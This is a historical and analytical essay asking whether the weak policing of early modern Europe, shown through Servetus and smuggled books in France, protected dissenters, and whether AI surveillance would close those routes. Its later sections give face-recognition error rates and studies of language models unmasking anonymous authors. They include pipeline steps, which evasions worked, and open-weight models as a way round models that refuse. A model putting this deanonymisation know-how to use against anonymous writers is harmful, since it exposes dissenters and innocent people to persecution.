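# Weak policing in early modern Europe, and whether AI surveillance would close dissenters' escape routes

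## The argument that a divided Europe protected dissenters

Between about 1500 and 1800, Europe was divided into many kingdoms, republics, principalities and free cities, most of which competed with their neighbours. Historians and economists have long made the fragmentation argument, which holds that this division protected dissent because no single ruler could suppress a person or an idea everywhere. A ruler could burn a book and threaten its author, but the author could cross into the next state, and a printer there could reprint the book. A dissenter here is anyone who expresses religious, political or scientific views that their government tries to suppress.

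The argument dates from the eighteenth century and has usually been used to explain why modern science and economic growth began in Europe. It now also bears on AI surveillance. Software can now read messages, recognise faces and trace the writers of anonymous texts at low cost. Whether rival states would still shelter dissenters under those conditions depends on why they did so in the past.

### Gibbon, Hume and Kant

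The English historian Edward Gibbon made this argument in 1776, in the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. In the chapter that appears online as CCEL's *The Constitution In The Age Of The Antonines*, he compared a modern European who had angered his king with a Roman who had angered the emperor. The European could leave his king's small territory and find abroad "a secure refuge", a new career and the freedom to complain. The Roman had nowhere to go, since "the empire of the Romans filled the world". Rome sent its exiles to a rock in the Aegean or to the banks of the Danube and, according to Gibbon, needed no guards there, because a fugitive could not hope to cross the vast stretch of land and sea around him "without being discovered, seized, and restored to his irritated master". The lands beyond the frontier held deserts, hostile tribes and dependent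 kings who would gladly hand over a fugitive to keep the emperor's favour.

Gibbon argues that a Roman could not escape the emperor for two reasons. No independent state would take him in, and the emperor's officers would catch him on the way. Gibbon offers little evidence for the second reason. In a footnote, he describes a Roman knight who set out for the Parthian empire but was stopped at the straits of Sicily, and whom the emperor Tiberius did not even bother to punish. One arrest is weak evidence that an ancient empire could find a man anywhere inside its borders. In the European half of the comparison, Gibbon describes the fugitive leaving without mentioning any officers who might stop him.

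In *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West*, which appeared in a later volume, Gibbon counted twelve kingdoms, three republics and a variety of smaller states in Europe. He thought that "fear and shame" before other rulers restrained the bad ones, and that competition between states sped up learning.

David Hume had made a different point in 1742. He wrote that small states favour learning "by stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power". The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005), in *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development*, treats this passage as one of the idea's two starting points. By "authority" Hume meant the influence of reputation. A celebrated author can dominate opinion much as a king dominates subjects, but jealous neighbouring states are slow to adopt each other's judgements, so a fashionable error is stopped at some border.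 This does not require anyone to flee. Hume was worried about uniform opinion, and its extreme form, in which nobody can any longer change a single prevailing set of values, is now called value lock-in.

Immanuel Kant's *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784) argued that rivalry between European states gave rulers a selfish reason to allow more freedom. The states had become so entangled that none could neglect its own culture without losing influence over the rest. A ruler who infringed civic freedom would hurt commerce and so weaken the state abroad. Kant therefore expected rulers who understood their own interest to relax their restrictions gradually, including those on religion. He did not expect the rivalry to last. He hoped that war and debt would drive states into a union, though he saw a danger that under such a union "the vitality of mankind may fall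 asleep".

### Mokyr's version

Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for "having identified the prerequisites for sustained growth through technological progress" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025). His interest in dissenters follows from that work. New knowledge threatens people whose status depends on old knowledge, and if they can punish innovators, fewer people will risk innovating. He argues that Europe lowered that risk and raised the reward for innovating.

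The risk fell because rulers could not coordinate. To stamp out an idea, every authority within reach had to act against it and agree on which orthodoxy to defend. Only the Catholic Church might have organised such an effort, and the Reformation took whole countries out of its control. The conservative powers also fought among themselves. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV fell out with the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and denounced Cardinal Reginald Pole, who was leading the Catholic reaction in England, as a heretic. Mokyr (2007), in *The Market for Ideas and the Origins of Economic Growth*, contrasts this with the case of Jan Hus, the Bohemian reformer who was burned at the stake in 1415 after the conservative powers had acted together. Dissenters could find protection even if no state was tolerant on principle, as long as governments were not all intolerant of the same things at the same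 time. Some protectors believed in the dissenters they sheltered, and others took them in "simply to spite a rival ruler".

Thinkers took advantage of Europe's political division by moving between states. In 1723 the king of Prussia ordered the philosopher Christian Wolff to leave the realm within forty-eight hours or be hanged. Wolff found a post in Marburg, and in 1740 the next king invited him back. Others moved for money or company, and learned along the way whom they could turn to if they got into trouble. Mokyr thinks that by the eighteenth century most rulers had realized that persecution did little good, and that many preferred to employ clever critics.

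To keep an idea in circulation, dissenters needed readers as well as refuge. Scholars had an international audience in the "Republic of Letters", a community that wrote in Latin and corresponded across borders. A treatise takes as much work to write for fifty readers as for five thousand, so an author confined to the readers of one duchy would have had little reason to begin. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Mokyr uses this point to answer the objection that the Indian subcontinent, the Middle East and Africa were also fragmented for long periods, but nothing similar happened there. He replies that Europe combined many governments with a single market for ideas. The international audience also kept printers in business. A printer in Leiden, for example, published Galileo's *Discorsi* in 1638, beyond the reach of the Roman censors.

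Mokyr acknowledges that fragmentation also brought ruinous wars between rival states, and remarks that the French and German wars of religion were hardly the "temperate" contests Gibbon described. In an interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Joel Mokyr on Clans, Corporations, and a Culture of Growth* (2026), he credited the economist Mark Koyama with explaining why Europe stayed divided. China faced invaders from the steppe and kept a unified state, while European powers mostly confronted one another.

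### What the record of moves can and cannot show

In the 2005 paper, Mokyr tested the argument's claim about movement on 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750. He drew them from the *Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, the *Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the Galileo Project, a database that the historian Richard Westfall compiled. He recorded how many times each person moved, whether they died outside their country of birth, and how far apart their towns of birth and death were. A Saxon who died in Berlin had changed rulers but was still in Germany, so Mokyr counted deaths abroad in two ways, once treating every small state as a country and once treating Britain, Germany and Italy as single units.

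| Born | Average number of moves | Died abroad, small states counted separately (%) | Died abroad, Britain, Germany and Italy as units (%) | Average distance, birth to death (miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1450–1500 | 4.23 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 341 |
| 1500–1550 | 4.82 | 50.0 | 26.2 | 265 |
| 1550–1600 | 3.87 | 46.0 | 21.7 | 284 |
| 1600–1650 | 3.37 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 257 |
| 1650–1700 | 3.31 | 31.6 | 12.3 | 305 |
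| 1700–1750 | 3.62 | 33.5 | 16.5 | 384 |
| All | 3.72 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 317 |

These people moved a lot given how bad the roads were, and more than a third died outside the state where they were born. Movement peaked among those born between 1500 and 1550, who worked during a period of severe religious persecution. It then declined, although better transport should have increased it. Mokyr takes the decline as a sign that fewer people needed to flee.

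The figures do not fully match his summary. He writes that all three measures follow a similar trend, but average distance is highest for the last group, born after 1700. He also describes mobility as extremely high in fragmented Germany and Italy. Germans did move often, 5.09 times on average, but Italians moved 3.33 times, below the average for the whole sample. Period, region and lifespan together account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the number of moves.

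The larger difficulty is that scholars moved to study, to earn a living or for personal reasons that included religious freedom, and Mokyr found that he could not separate these motives without studying each life closely. His count of moves also includes those within a single state. And the argument fits almost any result, because it can explain frequent movement by thinkers' ability to escape and infrequent movement by rulers having given up chasing them. Mokyr concedes a version of this when he notes that some innovators never had to flee because their governments knew that they could.

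The sample comes from biographical dictionaries, which list people whose work survived, so a writer whom the authorities silenced at twenty-five is unlikely to appear in it. Only 24 of the 1,185 people came from the Middle East and Asia, too few to show that Europe was different. The sample is good evidence that learned Europeans could travel and find work under other governments, but weak evidence that travel saved them from persecution. It does not record whether any official tried to stop them.

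### Rivalry and weak policing

That missing information matters to the whole argument, which depends on two conditions. Rivalry between states gave a foreign ruler a reason to admit a dissenter and refuse to return him. Weak policing meant that the dissenter's own ruler could rarely find him, watch the roads or keep his books out of the country.

The life of Tommaso Campanella, an Italian monk and philosopher, shows that a rival state's welcome was of little use to a dissenter in jail. He spent twenty-seven years in a Neapolitan jail for plotting against Spanish rule. Powerful patrons abroad made the jail more bearable, and he wrote seven books in it, but for most of that time they could not get him out. The French court, anxious to embarrass Spain, honoured him when he later arrived in Paris.

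Mokyr does mention weak policing, in scattered remarks. News travelled so slowly between province and capital that governments could rarely control daily affairs. Smugglers carried forbidden books back over the border and made the official lists of banned titles "essentially meaningless". Universities, boroughs and guilds ran their own courts. Mokyr treats most of this as fragmentation, a division of power within states that matched the division between them. He writes that Giordano Bruno, whom Rome executed in 1600, and the few others who met the same end "had been careless", which implies that a careful man could expect to stay out of the authorities' reach.

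The fragmentation argument's reliance on weak policing most likely goes unstated so often because the argument is a comparison. Gibbon asked how modern Europe differed from Rome, and Mokyr asked how it differed from China. No government before 1800 had the means to watch a whole population, so poor surveillance was common to both sides of each comparison and could not explain the difference. Short restatements then omit it altogether. After the 2025 prize, Econlib wrote that "people could move (or flee) if their ideas were being suppressed", and the economist Brian Albrecht wrote that "No single authority could suppress new ideas across the continent." Both sentences concern the number of authorities, and neither addresses how much any one of them could do within its own territory.

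These governments lacked what is generally called state capacity, the practical ability to carry out decisions, which includes taxing, gathering information, policing and punishing. A government can improve at one of these without improving at the others. Earlier versions of the fragmentation argument, by the economic historians Eric Jones and Douglass North, stressed that competition limited what rulers could take from their subjects. Mokyr objects that Britain had one of the most successful economies and some of the heaviest taxes. Yet justices of the peace, local magistrates "who often had their own views", handled much of Britain's everyday administration.

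A state could be good at collecting taxes and still be poor at finding dissenters, because the two tasks require different knowledge. An excise officer has to count the barrels in a brewery but does not need to know what the brewer reads. To find the author of an anonymous pamphlet, a government needs informers, intercepted letters, descriptions of faces and clerks with time to compare them. Weak surveillance was not simply a product of the period, since Mokyr names Spain as a country where church and crown worked together closely enough to keep new ideas out. A state's ability to police dissent is also distinct from its willingness to do so. England after 1695 raised more in tax and censored less, and a government that can find its critics but leaves them alone is tolerant rather than weak.

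### Five steps

To keep being heard, a dissenter has to complete five steps: stay unidentified, leave, be let in elsewhere, be safe there, and get work back to readers at home. Political scientists use the term "exit" for leaving to escape a state's control rather than protesting from inside it. A host state is one that lets the dissenter in, whether from principle, indifference or rivalry. The two supports help at different steps.

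| Step | Help from rivalry between states | Help from weak policing |
|---|---|---|
| Staying unidentified | Little, apart from foreign presses that hide a book's origin | Nearly all of it |
| Leaving | A foreign border close by | Roads and frontiers without effective checks |
| Being let in elsewhere | A ruler with a motive to admit a neighbour's critic | Entry without permission, where the host does not check either |
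| Being safe there | Refusal to hand the exile over | A home government with few agents abroad |
| Getting work back to readers | Presses outside the home censor's jurisdiction | Smuggling |

A dissenter who succeeded at one step could still fail at the next. Many exiles settled in the Netherlands, but even there Spinoza's publisher thought it wise to stay hidden. According to Mokyr's article for VoxEU, he printed the *Tractatus* in Amsterdam but put "Hamburg" on the title page. Bernardino Ochino, an Italian friar summoned by the Roman Inquisition, found hosts easily but struggled to keep them. He fled to Geneva and then went to England, where he stayed until the Catholic Mary Tudor took the throne. He was unwelcome in Zurich and moved on to Poland, which banished him in 1564 at the papacy's urging. Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant and sceptic, lived in Rotterdam until his death, but the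 hangman burned one of his books in Paris. His brother Jacob died in a French jail, reputedly because the authorities could not capture Pierre.

A dissenter could find safety abroad and still not reach readers at home. Chu Shun-shui, a Chinese scholar loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty, fled in the seventeenth century to Annam, in present-day Vietnam, where he went to prison, and then to Japan, which refused him twice before letting him stay. He became the adviser of a great lord there, but his work remained unknown in China for more than two centuries, until a later generation of refugees came across it in Japan after 1898.

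The table does not settle whether rivalry between states would still protect dissenters if policing became strong. Kant's reasoning gives some grounds to think it would. In his account, rulers ease repression because it reduces their trade and power, and better policing would not prevent those losses. But a government that can identify its few real opponents may be able to leave everyone else's business alone, and so lose less. Gibbon's account of Rome suggests that rivalry would not be enough, because a foreign king cannot shelter a fugitive whom the emperor's men catch on the road.

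## Michael Servetus and how a hidden writer is identified

The Spanish theologian and physician Michael Servetus avoided identification, the first of the five steps, for some twenty years. In July 1531, when he was about twenty, he published *De Trinitatis Erroribus* ("On the Errors of the Trinity"), an attack on the doctrine that God is three persons in one. Catholics and mainstream Protestants both held that doctrine, so the book made him a heretic in most of Europe. He published it under his own name, and followed it with a second book on the Trinity in 1532. With the Inquisition after him, he moved to France and took the name Michel de Villeneuve, a surname that echoed Villanueva de Sigena, the Aragonese town where he was probably born.

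Under the new name he studied in Paris, edited Ptolemy's *Geography*, wrote about medicinal syrups and qualified as a doctor. He settled in Vienne, a town on the Rhône south of Lyon, as personal physician to the archbishop, Pierre Palmier. In 1548 and 1549 the French crown naturalised him as Villeneuve, which gave him genuine papers in a false name.

### The letters from Geneva

At the start of 1553 Servetus paid to have a third theological book, *Christianismi Restitutio* ("The Restoration of Christianity"), printed secretly in Vienne without his name. To identify him, the authorities had to link the anonymous book to Servetus, and Servetus to the archbishop's doctor. John Calvin, the Protestant reformer in Geneva, could do both. They had corresponded for years, and Servetus had sent Calvin an early version of the book. In February 1546 Calvin wrote to a colleague that if Servetus ever came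 to Geneva, he would not let him leave alive.

The exposure began with a family quarrel about religion. Guillaume de Trie, a French Protestant and friend of Calvin who had moved to Geneva, had a Catholic cousin in Lyon, Antoine Arneys. Arneys wanted him to return to the Catholic Church and complained that Geneva lacked discipline. De Trie replied that the Catholics were the lax ones, since they were tolerating a heretic in Vienne who deserved to burn. He gave Servetus's real name and alias, and enclosed the opening pages of the book. *The question of Calvin's involvement in the trial of Servetus at Vienne* (Ra, 2002) and the essay *Michel Servetus* both date the letter to 26 February 1553, though some accounts give 16 February.

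Arneys passed the letter to the authorities in Lyon, and it reached the inquisitor Matthieu Ory. On 16 March officials in Vienne summoned the doctor, Villeneuve, and gave him two hours to appear, long enough to destroy any incriminating papers. They searched his rooms and found nothing useful. Over the next two days they questioned the printer, his workmen and their families, who all denied everything. Servetus knew the investigators. According to Ra, he had cured the daughter of the vice-bailiff, Anthony de la Court, and the king's lieutenant general in the province was another friend. Ory had an accusation that named him, but no proof that Villeneuve was Servetus or that he had written the book.

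Ory had Arneys write back to Geneva for more. On 26 March de Trie sent several letters that Servetus had written to Calvin in his own hand, and a few days later he sent pages from Calvin's main work, the *Institutes*, with Servetus's angry notes in the margins. Historians still argue about Calvin's part in this. Ra concludes that Calvin "had no involvement in the trial of Vienne". That is hard to accept in full, because the decisive evidence was Calvin's own correspondence, which Ra describes as sent reluctantly. But there is no proof for some critics' allegation that Calvin dictated de Trie's letters.

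De la Court arrested Servetus on 4 April by asking him to visit sick prisoners in the local jail and then locking him in. At his first interrogation, on 5 April, Servetus gave his name as Villeneuve and denied writing any theology. When the inquisitors showed him the annotated pages, he conceded that the handwriting might be his. The next day, faced with the letters to Calvin, he wept and claimed to be a different man who had only played the part of Servetus. At four in the morning on 7 April, wearing a robe over his day clothes, he asked the jailer for the key to the garden, then climbed onto a terrace and jumped down into the courtyard. The jailer's wife discovered the escape two hours later, and by the time the authorities shut the town gates he had gone. On 17 June the court condemned him, and the executioner burned his effigy.

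On 13 August, four months and six days after his escape on 7 April, Servetus was in Geneva, apparently on his way to Italy. (Ra gives the gap as three months and six days, which is a miscount.) By the usual account, he went to hear Calvin preach, someone recognised him, and officers arrested him after the service. Servetus said they arrested him at an inn. The French authorities asked Geneva to hand him over, but Geneva refused, tried him and burned him at the stake on 27 October 1553.

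Geneva and the French Inquisition were bitter enemies, and Ory had recently been trying to burn five of Calvin's students. But their rivalry worked against Servetus. De Trie exposed him to embarrass Catholics for letting a heretic live freely in Vienne. Geneva later refused to return him, which would have saved another exile, but Protestants then executed him themselves. Mokyr's argument depends on governments persecuting different views, and Geneva and the Inquisition agreed on the Trinity. Servetus had stayed safe for twenty years because few people knew both of his names, and he escaped in April because his jail was badly guarded.

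### What papers could prove in 1553

The officials in Vienne could not settle the matter by asking for the doctor's papers. The historian Valentin Groebner explains why in *Ready for Inspection* (2006), an interview with David Serlin. Travellers had carried passes since the Middle Ages, but any sovereign could issue them, and Europeans did not have to carry a passport from their own country until the second half of the 1850s. British travellers used to buy theirs in France or Belgium because they cost less there. A seal or stamp on such a document showed which authority had issued it but did little to show that the bearer was the person described, and anyone with the right skills could copy it.

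The descriptions were poor too, because before photography people mostly described a stranger by his clothes, and he could disguise himself by changing his coat. Groebner knows of no mention of eye colour before the eighteenth century. From the later sixteenth century several governments tried to register everyone who moved through their territory, and he thinks none succeeded. Philip II of Spain wanted to identify every emigrant to the Americas, to keep out convicted heretics, runaway priests and the descendants of Jews and Arabs. His clerks compiled tens of thousands of files before one of them realised that the documents inside were forgeries.

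Informers were much better than registers at exposing people. Venice employed official spies, and Florence put up boxes for anonymous accusations. The Servetus case closely fits this pattern. Someone named him in a private letter, samples of his handwriting convinced the judges, and he was arrested in Geneva after someone happened to recognize him. Each step depended on someone who already knew him rather than on a government record, so a hidden writer whose acquaintances kept quiet could stay hidden for life.

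In the 2006 interview, Groebner predicted that biometrics, which identifies people by bodily measurements, would fail as Philip's archive had, because the work of collecting and ordering the data would overwhelm its use. Later tests have contradicted his prediction, at least for faces.

### Searching for a face

Face search software finds the face in a picture and passes it through a neural network, a program trained on a very large number of photographs. The network converts the face into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists, even if the lighting or hairstyle differs, and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones.

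At a passport gate, the software compares the traveller's list with one other list, made from the passport photograph. In a one-to-many search, it compares the list with every entry in a gallery, a stored collection of faces with names attached, and gives each entry a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and any entry that scores above it counts as a match. The search can fail to return the right entry for someone who is in the gallery (a miss) or return somebody else for a person who isn't (a false positive). A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more misses. A larger gallery makes the search harder because it contains more people who look alike.

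The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms submitted by companies, distinguishes two ways of using them. In a police investigation after a crime, the score threshold can be zero, so the software returns the closest faces whatever their scores, and a human examiner decides whether any of them is the right person. Where the software acts without an examiner, as at an aircraft boarding gate or on the Moscow metro, the threshold must be high enough to make false positives rare.

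The best algorithms now miss very few people in good photographs. In July 2024 ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave the miss rate of a leading algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, as 0.15 per cent, or three misses in every 2,000 searches, with false positives held to a fixed low rate. For the August 2025 round, Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithms consistent performance in NIST tests* put the American company ROC's miss rate at "just below 0.001 percent" in a search of border photographs against 1.6 million faces. Someone probably misread a proportion as a percentage, in which case the rate would be about 0.1 per cent, in line with the NEC result. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, announced that it had come first in NIST's largest test, a search of 12 million police photographs. It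 also reported over 40 per cent fewer errors on visa and border photographs than its 2025 entry had made.

These results come largely from photographs that officials took of people facing the camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) attributed most of the remaining misses to ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor images. A street camera that films a man from above in the rain produces a poor image. Even the best algorithm cannot identify a person who is not in the gallery it searches.

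Whether a search exposed Servetus would have depended mostly on which photographs were in the gallery. Suppose the University of Toulouse, where he studied law under his own name in the late 1520s, had photographed him. When he applied for naturalisation as Villeneuve in 1548, a routine search would have returned that photograph and given a clerk the link between the two names that Ory lacked five years later. If he had never studied in France, the crown would have needed pictures from Spain, Basel or Strasbourg, where he had also lived, and rival governments might have refused to share them. Today a government can collect the photographs that people and institutions post on the open web without needing anyone to share them.

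### Naming the writer of a text

A face search could have shown that Servetus and Villeneuve were the same man, but not that he had written an anonymous book. Ory needed handwriting to make that link, and a printed or typed text contains none. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language models could identify an author from the words alone. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can read, translate, summarise, write and program.

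In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested whether a model could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a model that could search the web. It identified 226 people (67 per cent) correctly, named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars and took minutes, where a human investigator might have needed hours.

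The same team then tested matching on a larger scale. A model summarised what each person had revealed about their work, interests and habits. The software turned each summary into a list of numbers, much as face search does with a photograph, and retrieved the closest candidates. A stronger model read those candidates, chose the most likely one or none, and gave a confidence score. The researchers could keep wrong answers to 1 in 100 of the names they gave by accepting only high scores, but this left more people unidentified.

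| What the researchers matched | People sought | Candidates | Share identified with 99% of answers right | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn pages to Hacker News accounts | 987 | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| One Reddit user's earlier and later posts, a year apart | about 5,000 | about 10,000 | about a third | near 0% |

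The middle row is a useful corrective to the others, because the model usually failed when the researchers gave it only each person's opinions about films. People became easier to identify as they revealed more small details. Under a looser standard, which required 90 per cent of the model's answers to be right, it identified 3.1 per cent of people who had mentioned just one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The number of candidates mattered less than one might expect. In the LinkedIn test, at the same looser standard, the share identified fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would be about 45 per cent with a million, though they extended a trend line well beyond their data to get that figure.

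Newer models can sometimes identify a writer without the search. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the person's writing. Their largest test used 15,136 confidential reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of the reviews, and Claude Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older, did so for 49 per cent.

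Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31 per cent of recent comments from the discussion site Reddit, and for 69 per cent of those by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. It got 79 per cent right in a forum for C++ programmers but 13 per cent in one about anthropology, perhaps because AI companies train their models heavily on discussions of programming. Someone who wanted the real name behind a username would still have to do the kind of matching that Lermen and colleagues tested.

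The confidence scores make the method more useful to an investigator than one would expect from the averages. When Fable 5.2 was at least 25 per cent confident, it was right 87 per cent of the time, and only 0.3 per cent of all its answers were wrong and given with at least 80 per cent confidence. A police force could ignore the low-confidence answers and pursue the rest. It would still accuse some innocent people, and their number would grow if it searched a whole population for dissenters it did not already know about.

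A model of this kind would easily have linked the book to Servetus. He had published two books on the Trinity under his own name, and he came back to the subject with the same hostility. Linking Servetus to Villeneuve from texts would have been harder, since Villeneuve published on geography, astrology and medicine. Judging by the film forums, matching works poorly when two bodies of writing have little in common. But Servetus had lived a distinctive life, as a Spaniard who had served the emperor's confessor and later studied mathematics and medicine in Paris, and the models exploit this sort of detail.

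### What still defeats identification

How well the experiments apply to real dissenters depends on who their subjects were. The Hacker News users had published links to their real names, so they had no strong reason to hide. The conference reviewers were researchers, many of whom had published papers that were probably in the models' training data. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) used 822 artificial interviews based on the lives of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to their own websites. The best models, with web search, identified 47 to 48 per cent of these people.

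The figure for people who had not advertised themselves is far lower. Anthropic has released 1,250 anonymised interviews with scientists, creative workers and others about their use of AI. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes an attempt to identify all the speakers, which produced verifiable evidence for 53 of them, about 4 per cent. Wen and Li made their own attempt and confirmed 43. Some correct guesses may have gone unconfirmed, because nobody outside the company has a list of the real names. Even so, most of the interviewees seem to have stayed anonymous, because they had left little in public that a model could match to their words.

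A writer with no earlier published work is therefore hard to name. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. This protects a student writing a first pamphlet better than it protects a well-known critic using a pseudonym. The protection also weakens as the writer publishes more, because each new text gives later models more to compare. Deleting old posts does not remove them from models already trained on them.

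Disguising the text helps somewhat. When Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in interviews that models had previously identified, at least one model still identified 85 per cent of a sample. Adding plausible false details worked better, halving average accuracy, though several models treated the contradictions as transcript errors. Desai and colleagues found that AI paraphrasing gave partial protection. It changes the style but keeps the author's subject and opinions, which a dissenter usually cannot remove without defeating the purpose of writing.

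Some models refuse to unmask people, but a government can instead run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use beyond its maker's control. The one open-weight model in the study by Desai and colleagues did badly when given only a single text, correctly attributing 5 per cent of the conference reviews. With web search, open-weight models caught up with the others, and two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's experiment were open-weight.

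A model's answer would be weak evidence in a court that requires proof. Ory already had a true accusation, and he still sought the handwriting from Geneva. But an uncertain identification is enough to start with, because a modern investigator with a probable name could likewise look for proof by seizing the suspect's computer or questioning his friends. A government that punishes people without a fair trial may not need any more evidence, but it would still have to catch the person. The inquisitors in Vienne had correctly identified Servetus by 6 April 1553, and the next morning he walked out of the town before anyone knew to close the gates.

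## The French book police and smuggled books, 1750 to 1789

Two centuries after Servetus escaped from Vienne, the French crown employed officials whose only job was to watch writers, printers and books. France was one of Europe's strongest monarchies and still required authors to submit manuscripts to a censor before publication, which England had stopped doing in 1695. Few early modern governments were better able to block the last of the five steps, getting work back to readers at home. Even so, the leading bookseller in Montpellier sold banned works by Voltaire from an ordinary shop.

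### Censors, permissions and the guild

To publish a book legally, a publisher applied to the Direction de la librairie, the royal office for the book trade, which sent the manuscript to a censor. If the censor approved it, the publisher could obtain a privilege, an exclusive right to print and sell the book. Approving the wrong book could ruin a censor's career. In July 1758 *De l'Esprit*, by the philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius, went on sale in Paris with a privilege. The royal council stopped the sale two weeks later, and the following February the Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, condemned the book to be burned. According to Cerf's study of royal censorship, the censor, Tercier, lost his post as censor and his job in the foreign ministry.

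Censors were therefore reluctant to vouch openly for many books that the office was willing to let through. The office gave these books tacit permission. *The Demand for Literature in France, 1769-1789* (Robert Darnton, 2016) describes this as a censor's approval without a privilege. The publisher usually put a foreign address on the title page to make the book seem imported. Other books circulated through informal, unrecorded arrangements with the police. There were several degrees of legality between a book with a privilege and one that could send its seller to the Bastille.

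The Paris booksellers' guild did much of the enforcement. Its members had the exclusive right to print and sell books in the capital, and they searched shops and printing houses and inspected crates arriving at the city gates. *Reading, Writing, and Publishing in Eighteenth-Century France* (Darnton 1971) explains that the crown trusted them with this work because they made money by hunting down illegal books, which undersold their own. A master printer who dabbled in forbidden books risked being expelled from the guild and losing a business he expected to leave to his family.

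### D'Hémery's files

The crown also had its own book police. Joseph d'Hémery became an inspector of the Paris book trade in 1748 and built up files on printers, booksellers, pedlars and authors. Darnton analysed the author files, which run from 1748 to 1753, in *The Great Cat Massacre and Other Episodes in French Cultural History* (1984). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, there are 501 of these files, all but 67 of them on published writers. D'Hémery recorded each person's name, age, birthplace, appearance and address, and wrote an account of their life.

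He relied heavily on informers. Gersmann, in *Un aperçu de « la vie des autres »*, quotes a letter of December 1748 from an informer who had called on d'Hémery as often as three times a day and hoped for official protection in return. With such help, the Paris police could routinely connect a text to a name, a face and an address. The inquisitor in Vienne had managed this only because of a family quarrel in Geneva. Denis Diderot, who was in the police files, spent about three months of 1749 in the prison at Vincennes for what he had written.

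One energetic inspector could write five hundred reports in about five years, roughly two a week, because Paris had few writers, but he could not have covered the city's readers in the same way. Knowing who wrote a book did not necessarily stop it, either. French officials knew who Voltaire was and that he lived at Ferney, a short ride from the printers of Geneva.

### Thirty sets of Voltaire

By the middle of the century, dozens of publishing houses operated just outside France, from Amsterdam through the Rhineland and Switzerland to Avignon, which belonged to the pope. Darnton writes that they produced nearly all the works of the Enlightenment but made most of their money by pirating books that had already sold well in Paris. No international copyright agreement existed, so they broke no law where they worked. Their governments could tolerate this profitable trade even if they had no quarrel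 with France and no love of free thought.

The best documented of these houses is the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, or STN, which left an archive of about 50,000 letters. It began business in 1769 in Neuchâtel, a small Swiss principality under the king of Prussia. Neuchâtel had censors too, and Inderwildi (2010), in *Acteurs et réseaux commerciaux dans la librairie d'Ancien Régime*, notes that its French and Bernese neighbours kept a close and sometimes intrusive watch on its presses.

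On 16 August 1770 Isaac-Pierre Rigaud, the biggest bookseller in Montpellier, ordered thirty sets of Voltaire's *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie* from the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN), a Swiss publisher. The STN was printing a pirated edition in nine volumes, and nobody could legally sell the work in France. *What Is the History of Books?* (Darnton 1982) traces the order through the STN's correspondence. The direct route, through Lyon and down the Rhône, was quick and cheap, but customs officers sealed each crate at the border, the booksellers' guild and a royal inspector examined it in Lyon, and officials in Montpellier inspected it again. A much longer route crossed the Alps to Turin and Nice, which was not yet French, and continued by sea to Marseille.

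Rigaud chose the route through the Alps because he trusted his agent in Marseille to get the crates ashore. The first shipment left on 9 December 1770. (Darnton's article gives 1771, which cannot be right because the later shipments arrived before then.) The shipment reached Montpellier after March, when Rigaud's competitors were already selling three volumes of the original Geneva edition. The second and third volumes came in July, damaged by rough handling and with heavy shipping charges. The STN then hired a marginal dealer in Lyon, Joseph-Louis Berthoud, who got volumes four and five past the guild inspectors before he went bankrupt.

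In September 1771 the French government put a heavy duty on imported books, and Rigaud suspended all his foreign orders. In December the STN's agent in Nice still sent him volume six through Sète, a port officially closed to books. After the government cut the duty, one of the STN's directors went to Lyon and persuaded a more dependable dealer, J.-M. Barret, to clear the crates through the guild there. The last three volumes arrived by June 1772, and Rigaud ordered a dozen more sets.

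Every volume got through, but the order took almost two years to complete, partly for reasons unrelated to the police. The STN was still printing the work when Rigaud ordered it, and it lost time when Voltaire promised it a corrected text and then backed out because his Geneva printer objected.

### False papers and insurance

French customs procedure made dealers like Barret valuable. At the border an officer sealed each crate of books and issued an *acquit à caution*, a permit that protected it from inspection until it reached its destination. An official bookdealer there opened the crate, certified on the back of the permit that the contents were legal, and sent the permit back to the border with the driver. A dealer in league with the publisher would certify illegal books, then sell them himself or send them on towards Paris for a commission. Officials did not inspect shipments that began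 inside France, so the crates could travel openly by wagon to a store outside the capital, usually in Versailles. From there smugglers took the books into Paris a few at a time, in false-bottomed trunks, in their breeches and occasionally in the coach of the chief of police.

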